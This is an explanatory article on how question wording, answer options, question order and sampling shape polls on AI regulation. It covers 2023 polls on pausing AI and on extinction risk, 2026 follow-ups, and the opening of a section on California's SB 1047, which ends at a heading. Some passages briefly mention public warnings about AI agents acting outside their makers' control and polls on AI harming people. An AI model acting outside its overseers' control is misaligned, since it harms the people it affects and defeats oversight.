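# Conflicting polls on AI regulation and how question wording shapes them

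## How a survey question shapes the answer

Some pollsters have found that most American voters oppose letting Congress block state AI laws, while others have found that most want a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws.

An opinion poll estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers that a few hundred or a few thousand people give to a fixed list of questions. Since 2023 many organisations have paid for polls asking whether governments should regulate AI, whether companies should stop building the most capable systems, and whether AI could cause a catastrophe. These clients include campaign groups that want stricter rules, industry bodies that want lighter or more uniform ones, think tanks, universities and news organisations. Polling firms also run surveys without a client. Whoever pays usually has some say over the questions, which sometimes explains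 why two polls clash. But two pollsters with no stake in the matter can also find opposite majorities, because people's answers depend on the wording, the options and whatever came earlier in the questionnaire.

A wording effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question about the same subject. Survey researchers have measured such effects since the early 1940s, mostly on subjects unrelated to AI, such as crime, Soviet journalists and speeches against democracy. Those older experiments are still the easiest way to see what may be happening in the newer polls.

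### Why answers move

The political scientists Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have no existing opinion on most issues, contrary to the usual assumption that a poll question simply records one.

Zaller and Feldman started from a 1980 study by the National Election Studies, an American academic survey, which interviewed the same people twice, six months apart. It asked whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, and whether the government should cut services to save money. Only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse had suggested in 1964 that many people have no real belief on such matters and pick an option more or less at random, out of politeness to the interviewer. Later scholars replied that people do have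 stable attitudes and that vague questions measure them badly. Zaller and Feldman thought people's answers changed because they have too many opinions.

Their theory is based on "considerations", which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. Someone who thinks of Pentagon waste while answering a question on defence spending, for example, has raised a consideration. They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues and answer a question by averaging the ones in mind at that moment. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to think of something they have thought about recently, including anything just mentioned in the questionnaire. People who have thought hard about an issue have many considerations to average, while those who have barely thought about it may have only one, which then determines their answer.

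To check the assumption about conflict, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 pilot survey in which people answered policy questions and talked about them in their own words. Some answered first and then reported what had gone through their minds. Between 36% and 48% of them, depending on the issue, showed some sign of conflicting views. Others were asked to say what the question's main ideas brought to mind before they answered, and about three quarters of them showed such signs. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

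As Zaller and Feldman concede, none of this proves that the thoughts produce the answers. What people said just after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.7, but a person who has just picked a side may simply be defending it. For remarks people made beforehand, the correlation was about 0.4, though Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that gap to errors in recording the answers. Still, most people have presumably never thought much about whether a state should be able to impose testing rules on AI developers, so the theory predicts that the question itself will supply much of what they base their answers on.

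### Forbidding, allowing and the split ballot

The standard way to detect a wording effect is a split-ballot experiment, in which the pollster randomly divides the sample and gives each group a different version of the question. Because the groups are random, they should hold the same mix of opinions, within a margin of error that the pollster can calculate. If their answers differ by more than that margin, the pollster can attribute the difference to the wording.

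In the classic case, published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should "allow public speeches against democracy" and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Frankovic recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Not allowing speeches is logically the same as forbidding them, but "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can sound like approval, so people without strong views may be reluctant to choose either.

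Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran their own experiments with "forbid" and "allow" in the 1970s, and other researchers found similar gaps in New Zealand. The gap doesn't always appear. When an American survey in 1989 asked about a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, regards double-digit gaps as the exception. CBS ran an experiment on whether the Iraq war had been worth the cost. Early in the war, more people said yes when the question mentioned removing Saddam Hussein than when it mentioned only "the result of the war". In later polls the gap was small or absent. Frankovic does not offer a reason, but Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict this change, since people who have heard years of argument rely less on hints in the question.

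*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) points out that a split ballot tests whether two wordings get the same answers, but usually cannot identify the better wording. Neither 75% nor 54% is the true level of opposition to those speeches. Unlike the two halves of a split ballot, polls that different firms published in different months may differ in sample, date and surrounding questions as well as in wording, so blaming the wording for the whole gap is a guess, even when it is a good one.

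### Opinions on laws that do not exist

In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a law they had made up. Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection* gives the wording: "Some people say that the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed." Asked whether they agreed or disagreed, a third of respondents gave an opinion. Schuman and Presser got a similar result with two real bills that almost nobody could have heard of. Thirty-one percent gave an opinion on one of them, the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978.

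The finding has held up in other polls, though its strength varies. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that 9% of Britons polled by YouGov wanted to repeal the imaginary act and 9% wanted to keep it. When HuffPost and YouGov asked Americans about an imaginary Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act, nearly a quarter gave an opinion. Sturgis and Smith (2010) also found, in *Fictitious issues revisited*, that a significant minority of Britons were willing to judge policies that did not exist.

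Poll results depend heavily on whether people are offered a way to say they have no opinion. When Schuman and Presser added an explicit "no opinion" option, the share of people who gave a view on the obscure bills fell to 10% or less. Asking people beforehand whether they had an opinion typically raised the "don't know" share by 20 to 25 points across a range of subjects. Many policy polls do neither. Their forced-choice questions make people pick one of the listed answers, which often don't include "not sure."

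Whether a poll finds a majority can depend on whether it offers a "not sure" option. Suppose 45% favour a bill, 30% oppose it and 25% are unsure. If the pollster drops the option and the unsure split like everyone else, support rises to 60%. In most of Schuman and Presser's experiments, the ratio of supporters to opponents stayed roughly the same once they set the "don't know" answers aside, so supporters' lead may be real even if they are a majority only when the option is dropped.

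After reviewing the evidence in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2009) prefer to press people for an answer and then ask how strongly they hold it, rather than always offer "not sure". In one study of attitudes to nuclear power, 15% chose "don't know" when they could. Later in the same interview, nearly all respondents answered similar questions that lacked that option, and their answers helped to predict how they voted in a referendum months later. People also say "don't know" because they are torn, tired, or nervous about defending a view.

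David Moore, a former Gallup pollster, draws a different lesson. In *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, Moore (2011) describes a poll on New York City's bicycle lanes in which he asked people how upset they would be if the decision went against them. He counted those who answered "not too" or "not at all" as having no opinion. That left supporters and opponents about equal, with most of the city not engaged. Two other pollsters, who asked a forced-choice question at roughly the same time, reported overwhelming support and only 6% or 7% without a view. Moore's test is severe, since people can favour a bike lane and not be upset about losing it, but the forced choice hid how many people were not engaged. The nuclear study is also an easier case than most AI questions, because people with a referendum a few months away had probably met the arguments. It would be a stretch to assume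 the same of people who have never heard of the bill they are being asked about.

### Agreeing with the statement

Many polls give people a statement and ask whether they agree. Some people will agree with almost anything, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. In an experiment described by Kalton and Schuman, Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group about the reverse statement. If the format had no effect, the share of the first group that agreed should equal the share of the second that disagreed. Instead, 59.6% of the first group agreed and 43.2% of the second disagreed, so a majority blamed individuals in only one version.

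Krosnick and Presser compile several measures of the tendency to agree. Across ten studies, 52% of people on average agreed with an assertion, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across eight others, agreement with a statement was 14 points higher than support for the same view when people had to choose between two stated positions. They put the typical effect at around 10 points. It is larger among people with less schooling, and when the question is hard or the respondent is tired. This suggests that agreeing is a shortcut that skips most of the work of interpreting the question, searching memory, forming a judgment and fitting it to the options.

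They advise avoiding agree/disagree, true/false and yes/no questions altogether, but few pollsters follow this advice. So 55% agreement with a statement about AI is weak evidence that a majority holds that view, while 80% is much better.

### Arguments inside the question

Pollsters often explain an unfamiliar issue before asking about it. According to Kalton and Schuman, adding "or oppose" to "do you favour" tends to make little difference to the answers. But spelling out a real alternative often changes them a lot, because it can raise issues that respondents would not have thought of.

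Giving only one side's case is an obvious way to tilt a result, and a campaign may do it on purpose to learn which arguments work. Giving both sides is fairer, but Moore argues that it changes what the poll measures. He cites a 2010 question by ABC News and *The Washington Post* about full-body scanners at airports. It told people that supporters see better detection of weapons and that opponents see an invasion of privacy. In response, 64% supported the scanners, 32% opposed them and 4% were unsure. Moore doubts that anything like 96% of Americans had a view on scanners before they heard the question. The result is at best a forecast of what people would think if everyone heard those arguments in those words, and another pollster could choose different arguments or wording.

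In *Putting Things in Context* (2022), Chung, Trollip and colleagues at the polling firm HarrisX tested how much describing a topic can change people's support for it. They surveyed 12,053 American adults online about four little-discussed topics, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. For each topic, they randomly gave people either the question alone or the question with a neutral, favourable or unfavourable description. The table gives the percentage who said they supported each item.

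| Topic | No description | Neutral | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 45 | 69 | 66 | 60 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 41 | 54 | 53 | 45 |
| Plant-based meat | 32 | 35 | 33 | 29 |
| Blockchain regulation | 28 | 41 | 40 | 37 |

As the last column shows, even a description meant to put people off the GDPR left support 15 points higher than no description at all. The extra supporters came largely from the unsure, who fell from 46% to 29%. Plausibly, people learned from even a critical description that the GDPR is a privacy law, and many liked the idea. Support for plant-based meat barely moved, and the unfavourable text raised opposition from 25% to 32%. Most people already know roughly what plant-based meat is, which may explain the difference, but Chung and colleagues note that the answer options for that item carried extra explanation, so the two results aren't fully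 comparable. An AI bill is probably closer to the GDPR than to plant-based meat in how familiar it is to people. If so, a one-sentence summary of what the bill does could matter more than the arguments that follow it.

### What came before, and what was on the list

During the Cold War, researchers asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters, and 37% said yes. Another group was first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured. In that group, 73% then said the United States should admit communist reporters. Zaller and Feldman cite this as a clear case of a questionnaire bringing a consideration to mind, here presumably fair play.

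Question order can also have the opposite effect. In a British experiment that Kalton and Schuman report, 34% of people said driving standards had fallen, but only 27% did when a question about young drivers came first, perhaps because respondents assumed they had already covered young drivers. In many other experiments order made no difference, and nobody has a reliable rule for when it will. A striking figure from a poll on AI is therefore hard to judge without the questions that preceded it. The topline, the document that gives each question in full with the overall percentages, usually shows what those were if the pollster has published it in the original order.

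The order of the answer options also affects what people choose. People reading a list tend to favour options near the top, while people hearing one tend to favour the last ones they hear. Pollsters can deal with this by giving half the sample the options in reverse order.

Leaving an option off the list is harder to correct. Schuman and Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job. When offered five choices, all but about 1% chose from the list, and 59% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When people answered in their own words, only 21% gave an answer in that category, and nearly 60% gave answers that were not on the list. A poll that offers only strict AI regulation or none will get answers in those terms, even from people who might otherwise have said something else.

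### Margins of error and kinds of sample

The margin of error that news reports often attach to a poll covers only chance differences between random samples, though readers can mistake it for a measure of the poll's overall accuracy. If a pollster picks *n* people at random and a share *p* of them gives some answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 1,000 people split evenly, that is about 3 percentage points. If the pollster drew many such samples and asked the same question each time, about 95 in 100 results would fall within 3 points of the figure from asking everybody. The margin on the gap between "support" and "oppose" can be nearly twice as large.

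A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the effect of changing the question's wording. The HarrisX survey had a margin of 0.9 points, but support for the GDPR differed by 24 points depending on whether the question included a neutral description. Each version went to only about 1,260 people, but chance would still explain a gap of no more than about 4 points. A bigger sample makes the answer to a given question more precise but doesn't remove the effect of choosing that question. The margin also excludes errors from certain kinds of people never taking part, or from respondents misunderstanding the question or answering dishonestly.

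Polls also differ in whom they try to represent. A sample of adults stands for everyone aged 18 or over, including people who cannot vote. Registered voters are those who have signed up to vote. Likely voters are those the pollster thinks will probably turn out, usually based on what people say about their plans and their past voting, and firms judge this differently. A sample of adults suits a claim about what Americans think, while a sample of likely voters suits a claim about what will happen at the next election. When two polls on AI use different populations, that may explain some of the gap between them. Likely voters also tend to follow politics more closely, and Zaller and Feldman found that politically aware people had more to say about each issue. That should make their answers somewhat more stable, though wording and question order affect sophisticated respondents too.

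Finally, the pollster has to find people to survey. For a probability panel, researchers select people at random from the population. Pew Research Center draws addresses from a nearly complete list of US homes and writes to the residents by post. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up to take online surveys, often for small payments. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some people more and others less so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex, education and other traits. Most quick, cheap polls work this way. The margin-of-error formula assumes random selection, so an opt-in poll's published margin holds only if the weighting has removed the differences between people who join panels and people who don't.

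In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew, explains that anyone can join an opt-in panel, so some people rush through surveys for the money and others run AI programs that fill them in under false identities. Kennedy estimates that five such accounts could in principle earn $30,000 a month, compared with $22 for someone cheating on Pew's own panel. Pew sells no opt-in polls and has an interest in defending its own method, but Kennedy also acknowledges that opt-in and probability panels may give similar results for the views of all adults on a single topic, and that some probability polls have gone badly wrong through poor weighting. Opt-in polls do worse on young adults and on rare beliefs or behaviours.

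Careless and fraudulent respondents also tend to give positive answers, so on an opt-in panel they can add to the acquiescence of honest respondents. Pew Research Center found that they distorted answers on whether the country was heading in the right direction but had almost no effect on a question about which party people trusted more. By the same reasoning, they should distort answers to "do you support this AI safety law?" more than answers to a question that offers two policies described in equally attractive terms.

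## The 2023 polls on pausing AI and on human extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. More than 1,000 people soon signed the letter, many of them well known in the technology industry. In the first half of April, two organisations asked five groups of Americans about the idea, using four wordings, and support ranged from 51% to 69%.

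### Support for a six-month pause

On 3 April the polling firm YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Forty-one percent strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it, and 18% were not sure.

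The question gave only the supporters' credentials and reasons. After comments on the poll in the press and on social media, YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment on 7–11 April with 1,000 adult citizens. One group read only the question about a six-month pause. Another read the 3 April text. The third read that text with an added statement that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and endangered research with "enormous social and economic benefits".

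On 14 April the think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults its own version of the question. It toned down the description by saying that "some" technology leaders had signed, instead of more than 1,000, and included a short counterview from "other technology leaders". People could also choose a neutral answer, and 20% did. In the table, "neither" combines neutral and unsure answers, and all figures are percentages.

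| Survey | What people read first | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Supporters' view | 69 | 13 | 18 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nothing | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Supporters' view | 61 | 19 | 20 |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Both views | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April | Both views, toned down | 51 | 25 | 24 |

(Rethink Priorities quotes 58% for the bare question, where YouGov's own article has 57%. The difference is probably rounding.)

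YouGov's experiment was too small to support its conclusion that "question wording seems to have little effect here", though the conclusion may be true. Each version went to roughly 330 people, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between two versions. Support was 4 points higher when the question included the supporters' view, but the real effect could be zero or as much as 11 points.

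The two groups that read identical text about a week apart provide better evidence. Support was 69% in the first, polled on 3 April, and 61% in the second. Chance could explain a gap of about 5 points between samples of those sizes, or perhaps 7 after allowing for weighting, so something else probably changed. The bare question got 57% support, 12 points less than the 3 April poll. At face value, 8 of those points have nothing to do with the wording, which leaves 4 for the effect of including the supporters' view. Attributing all 12 to wording would overstate its effect about threefold.

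The 8-point drop is harder to explain. YouGov points out that the 3 April poll came shortly after the letter, when its warnings were fresh. The questionnaires also differed. On 3 April, respondents had just answered a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. In the later poll, they had just rated nine ways humanity might end, including nuclear war and an alien invasion. A six-month pause may have seemed less urgent after that. The later poll also excluded non-citizens, but they are too small a group to affect the result much.

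Rethink Priorities' 51% is 9 points below YouGov's result for the version with both views, again a larger gap than chance would easily explain. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, suggest that their more neutral framing may be the reason. The neutral answer option can't explain much of the gap, because the share of people who took neither side was only 4 points higher in the Rethink Priorities survey than in YouGov's version. Among people who took a side, 67% supported a pause in the Rethink Priorities survey and 75% in YouGov's.

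The framing explanation is plausible, but YouGov's experiment counts somewhat against it, because adding the critics' view lowered support by only one point. For framing to account for all 9 points, the change from "more than 1,000" to "some" and the different counterview would need a much larger effect than anything YouGov tested. Differences between the samples are at least as likely an explanation. Elsey and Moss recruited people through Prolific, an opt-in panel, and paid them about 93 cents each. They didn't mention AI in the invitation, and they dropped people who failed either of two attention checks. They then modelled how answers varied with age, education, party and other traits, and used census figures to estimate what the whole population would say. But this method can't correct for differences they didn't measure, such as how much Prolific members like new technology. The wording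 may account for anywhere from none to all of the 9 points.

In every version, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one. This is good evidence that more Americans liked the idea than disliked it in April 2023, but much weaker evidence of support for a law, because the question was about a short pause on "some kinds" of AI development and left open who would impose it. Elsey and Moss found no difference between the parties on the pause, although Democrats supported a federal regulator more than Republicans did. They suggest that people may have pictured a pause that the industry imposed on itself.

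Supporters didn't necessarily share the reasoning behind the letter either. Women were more likely than men to support a pause but more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. People who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to support a pause, which could reflect worries about jobs or cheating at school as easily as worries about losing control of AI.

The six-month proposal soon became outdated, and pollsters have since asked about longer pauses and about superintelligence. In September 2026, the news site Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because advanced AI could bring large benefits. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. That lead is narrower than in any of the 2023 polls, but it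 doesn't show that support has fallen, because pollsters in 2023 didn't ask people to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing.

### A regulator for AI, and good against harm

Rethink Priorities also reused two questions from a poll that Monmouth University had run eleven weeks earlier, before GPT-4 and the open letter came out. The results on these questions differed far more than those on the pause.

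In late January, interviewers for the Monmouth University Poll (2023) telephoned a random sample of 805 adults. They asked whether people favoured having a federal agency regulate AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices". The FDA (Food and Drug Administration) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine in the United States. Fifty-five percent were in favour and 41% opposed. When Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question in April, 70% were in favour and 21% opposed.

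Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, so chance can't explain a 15-point difference in support. Some of the difference may be a real change in opinion after weeks of news about GPT-4 and the letter. The samples also differed. In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 wanted the agency, compared with just under half of older adults. Rethink Priorities adjusted for age, but that wouldn't correct the result if older people on Prolific have views closer to young people's than other older people do.

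The answer format could also have contributed to the difference. Monmouth asked people whether they favoured or opposed the agency, while Rethink Priorities recorded a yes or no to whether AI should be regulated in this way, which leaves more room for acquiescence. Question order is a less likely explanation. Just before the agency question, Monmouth had asked about six uses of AI, and most people had rejected armed drones, robotic nurses, driverless delivery trucks and AI oversight of nuclear plant safety. If those questions had any effect, they should have increased support for a regulator.

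The two polls are about as closely matched as polls from different pollsters usually are, but their near-identical wording rules out only one explanation for the gap between their results and leaves the others open. Both polls show majority support for the agency, and the 55% from a random telephone sample is the more cautious figure to quote.

The other borrowed question was whether AI would do more good or more harm. In Monmouth's poll, 9% expected more good, 41% expected more harm, and 46% expected about equal amounts. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 48% expected more good, 31% expected more harm, and 19% expected an even balance. Either side of an argument about whether Americans are hostile to AI could therefore quote one of these polls.

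The polls were worded quite differently. Monmouth's interviewers defined AI as the ability of machines to make decisions and think as humans do, "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". Elsey and Moss suspect that this made people imagine something hostile. The question itself began, "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", which implies that AI doesn't exist yet. People who use a chatbot to write emails might reasonably think the question was about a different, stranger machine.

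Monmouth used the odd phrasing because it was repeating a question from its own 2015 poll, which had taken it from a 1987 survey by the research firm Cambridge Reports. The share expecting more good than harm was 20% in 1987, 11% in 2015 and 9% in 2023. It barely changed between the last two polls, even though ChatGPT had appeared two months before the 2023 one. This is the best reason to think that wording explains most of the gap with Rethink Priorities. After eight years of little change, the share is unlikely to have risen from 9% to 48% in eleven weeks, especially when the best-known news story about AI was a warning about it.

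The answer options also made a difference. Monmouth offered three, while Rethink Priorities offered finer gradations, so people who leaned slightly towards good or harm could say so instead of choosing "about equal". But the options can't explain the whole difference between the results. The share giving the middle answer was 27 points smaller in Rethink Priorities' poll. Even if all of those people had moved to "more good", Monmouth's 9% would have risen to only 36%. At least some of the remaining difference must come from people who would have expected more harm if they had answered Monmouth's version, or from differences between the samples.

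Neither poll is a good baseline for measuring how opinion has changed since, because that requires the same pollster to ask the same question again. Quinnipiac University has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Its March 2026 poll showed more people expecting harm than a year earlier. By September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed since March, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Americans seem to have become gloomier about AI between 2025 and 2026. Comparing Quinnipiac's 34% with Rethink Priorities' 48% would suggest the same thing, but only by luck, since comparing it with Monmouth's 9% would suggest the reverse.

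### What the extinction questions measured

In the same months, the three pollsters asked about human extinction in at least seven ways. The percentages run from 4% to 55%.

| Date in 2023 | Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Monmouth | Very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 55% |
| April | YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
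| April | YouGov | Very or somewhat likely that AI will end the human race, with no time limit | 44% |
| April | Rethink Priorities | At least moderately likely that AI will cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| April | Rethink Priorities | At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| April | Rethink Priorities | AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |

YouGov asked how concerned people were about AI causing human extinction in both of its April polls. In the first, on 3 April, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human ...", a total of 46% (YouGov, 2023). But they had just read about the open letter and its "profound risks", which could easily have frightened them. YouGov therefore moved the pause question to the end of the follow-up poll. It also asked about extinction in general before mentioning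 any cause, listed AI with eight other threats, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten said so, and YouGov didn't ask them how concerned they were. The total who were very or somewhat concerned was again 46%.

That result is reassuring for YouGov because it shows that the 46% was not just a product of the letter. Question order could still have had an effect, since several things changed at once and their effects could have cancelled out.

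It is unclear what the 46% means because, as Elsey and Moss point out, people could take the question in several ways. They might be "concerned about the possibility" of extinction because they think it is likely, because it would be terrible, or because it keeps them awake at night. Almost everybody agrees that extinction would be terrible, so the question makes it easy to express concern.

YouGov's list of threats suggests how readily people say they are concerned about human extinction. Two thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about world war. The figure was 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change, 46% for AI, 37% for an asteroid and 25% for an alien invasion. The AI figure is less alarming when a quarter of Americans also say they are concerned that aliens will wipe out humanity.

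Before YouGov mentioned any causes, only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race. That figure should have been the highest in the poll, because anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity also fears that humanity will end. YouGov calls the discrepancy an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more probable than a vague one that includes it. It also fits Zaller and Feldman's theory, because naming a threat brings it to mind. On that account, some of the concern about AI appears only because a pollster has mentioned AI.

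Some of it may also come from careless answers. In YouGov's follow-up, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Monmouth's random telephone sample had the opposite pattern, with 46% of people under 35 worried and 61% of those 55 and over. YouGov's age gap was about as wide for asteroids and alien invasions as for AI, and it disappeared for nuclear weapons and world war. Young respondents clicking without reading would produce roughly this pattern, since random clicking inflates rare fears much more than common ones. Pew Research Center has found that opt-in panels are least accurate on young adults and rare beliefs. Still, younger people may really be more fearful, and Monmouth interviewed too few of them for its pattern to be reliable.

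Monmouth's overall figure of 55% and YouGov's 46% are closer than they seem. YouGov showed people a "not sure" option, which 13% chose, while Monmouth's interviewers didn't offer one and almost nobody volunteered it. Among people who gave YouGov an opinion on 3 April, 53% were concerned. Monmouth's wording was also a little milder, since it asked whether AI "could eventually pose a threat" to humanity's existence, which can be true even if humanity survives.

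Asking how likely extinction is removes some of the ambiguity, but the results depend on the time frame and the answer options. YouGov set no deadline, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would end the human race, though they could have been thinking of the distant future. Rethink Priorities asked the same people about two time frames, using the same scale. It found that 22% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years. The drop from 22% to 9% is therefore a fairly clean measure of how much the time limit matters. The drop from 44% to 22% is a less clean measure because the answer options also differed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" and didn't count those answers in the 22%, but some people who chose it would probably have told YouGov "somewhat likely".

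Elsey and Moss worried that people might hide their real views to avoid looking unhinged or naive, so they also asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, compared with the 9% who said they believed it themselves. Perhaps a few people hid their fears, but people are also bad at guessing percentages, and Elsey and Moss put little weight on the result.

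Rethink Priorities got the 4% by asking people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI also ranked below climate change, asteroids and pandemics. The 4% is compatible with the 22%, because someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous but nuclear war more so would pick only nuclear war. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes from a longer list, and 16% included robots or AI. This doesn't show whether fear of AI has grown since 2023, since most of the difference could come from the two extra choices. In both polls, AI ranked behind the same four threats, and Republicans picked it more often than Democrats did.

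Finally, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. Seventy-two percent worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every harm from AI, including lost jobs, so daily worry about extinction alone must be rarer. The survey covered no other subjects, so we can't tell whether people worry any more about, for example, nuclear war. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were the most likely to worry, and worry was more closely associated with that expectation than with a belief in extinction from AI. Elsey and Moss suggest this is because losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction.

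One person with a consistent view could appear on different sides of these results. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century could tell YouGov they are very concerned, tell Rethink Priorities that extinction within 50 years is only slightly likely, choose nuclear war as the most likely cause, and go weeks without thinking about any of it. That person could be part of both the 46% a campaigner might cite and the 72% an opponent might cite.

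### Fear of extinction from 2023 to 2026

In September 2026, polls on extinction produced much higher numbers. According to Politico's summary, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents "said there's a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity". That looks like a 17-point rise from YouGov's 46% three and a half years earlier.

Politico's figure of 63% who see a "real possibility" combines three answers. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September and asked them to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% a moderate risk. A Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), adds that 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. The rest gave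 no answer.

The majority therefore depends on the 26% who chose a moderate risk. Politico could have reported just as accurately that 37% saw a significant risk or worse, or that 78% saw at least some risk. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning. According to Sputnik, two Anthropic employees said that week that AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity within a decade. Many people would call that a moderate risk, or a huge one, without thinking it would probably happen.

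Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters how likely it was that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 27% thought it likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That is less than half of Politico's 63%. The Argument's poll was taken three and a half months earlier and surveyed voters rather than all adults, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference between "likely" and a "moderate risk". Only 6% of the voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. The title of Jain's piece is a bit unfair to that 25%, because somebody can care about extinction and still put the cost of living first. The newer poll does repeat Rethink Priorities' finding that belief in the danger and daily worry about it are different things.

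The wording in these polls changed along with the date, so neither can show whether fear has grown. Repeated questions are better for that, and YouGov has kept its question almost unchanged. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 43% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov (2026) asked again from 31 March to 2 April 2026, and the total was 45% (18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned). The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points and covered citizens instead of all adults, and respondents answered many other questions about AI first. Those differences could mask a change of a few points, but not a rise of 17 points.

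In the same 2026 poll, 18% were very concerned about human extinction, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the loss of privacy, and 45% about AI replacing jobs. Even for the lowest of the fifteen harms on YouGov's list, the reinforcement of social biases, 37% were very concerned.

Monmouth's older series does show a real increase, but it came earlier. In 2015, 44% were very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In January 2023, 55% gave those answers to the same question. Answers to the good-or-harm question hardly changed between the two polls, so Monmouth had not simply reached a more pessimistic group of people. Attention to AI news doesn't seem to explain the increase, since people who had heard a lot about recent developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing.

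The repeated questions suggest that fear of extinction rose between 2015 and early 2023 and then stayed level until April 2026. They can't rule out a later jump. By September, executives at leading AI companies were publicly calling for slower development, and there had been warnings about AI agents acting outside their makers' control. Quinnipiac's poll that month found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The question was close to one Monmouth asked in January 2023, when 55% were worried. Between the two polls, the share answering "very" rose from 25% to 38%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll from the same month as Quinnipiac's, also found most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

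Quinnipiac's result is the best evidence for a recent rise because its wording is so similar to Monmouth's. But different pollsters ran the two surveys, and "could potentially threaten" is even easier to be concerned about than "could eventually pose a threat". A pollster could measure the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen halves of one sample YouGov's question and Quinnipiac's. YouGov would need to repeat its own question to measure the change in opinion. If the total is still about 45%, most of the difference between April and September came from wording. If it is closer to 60%, many Americans changed their minds over the summer of 2026.

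## California's SB 1047: majorities for and against one bill

In the summer of 2024, two groups on opposite sides of SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, polled people in the state about it. In July, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, found 59% in favour and 20% against. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce, a business association that opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against, just short of a majority.

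### What the bill required

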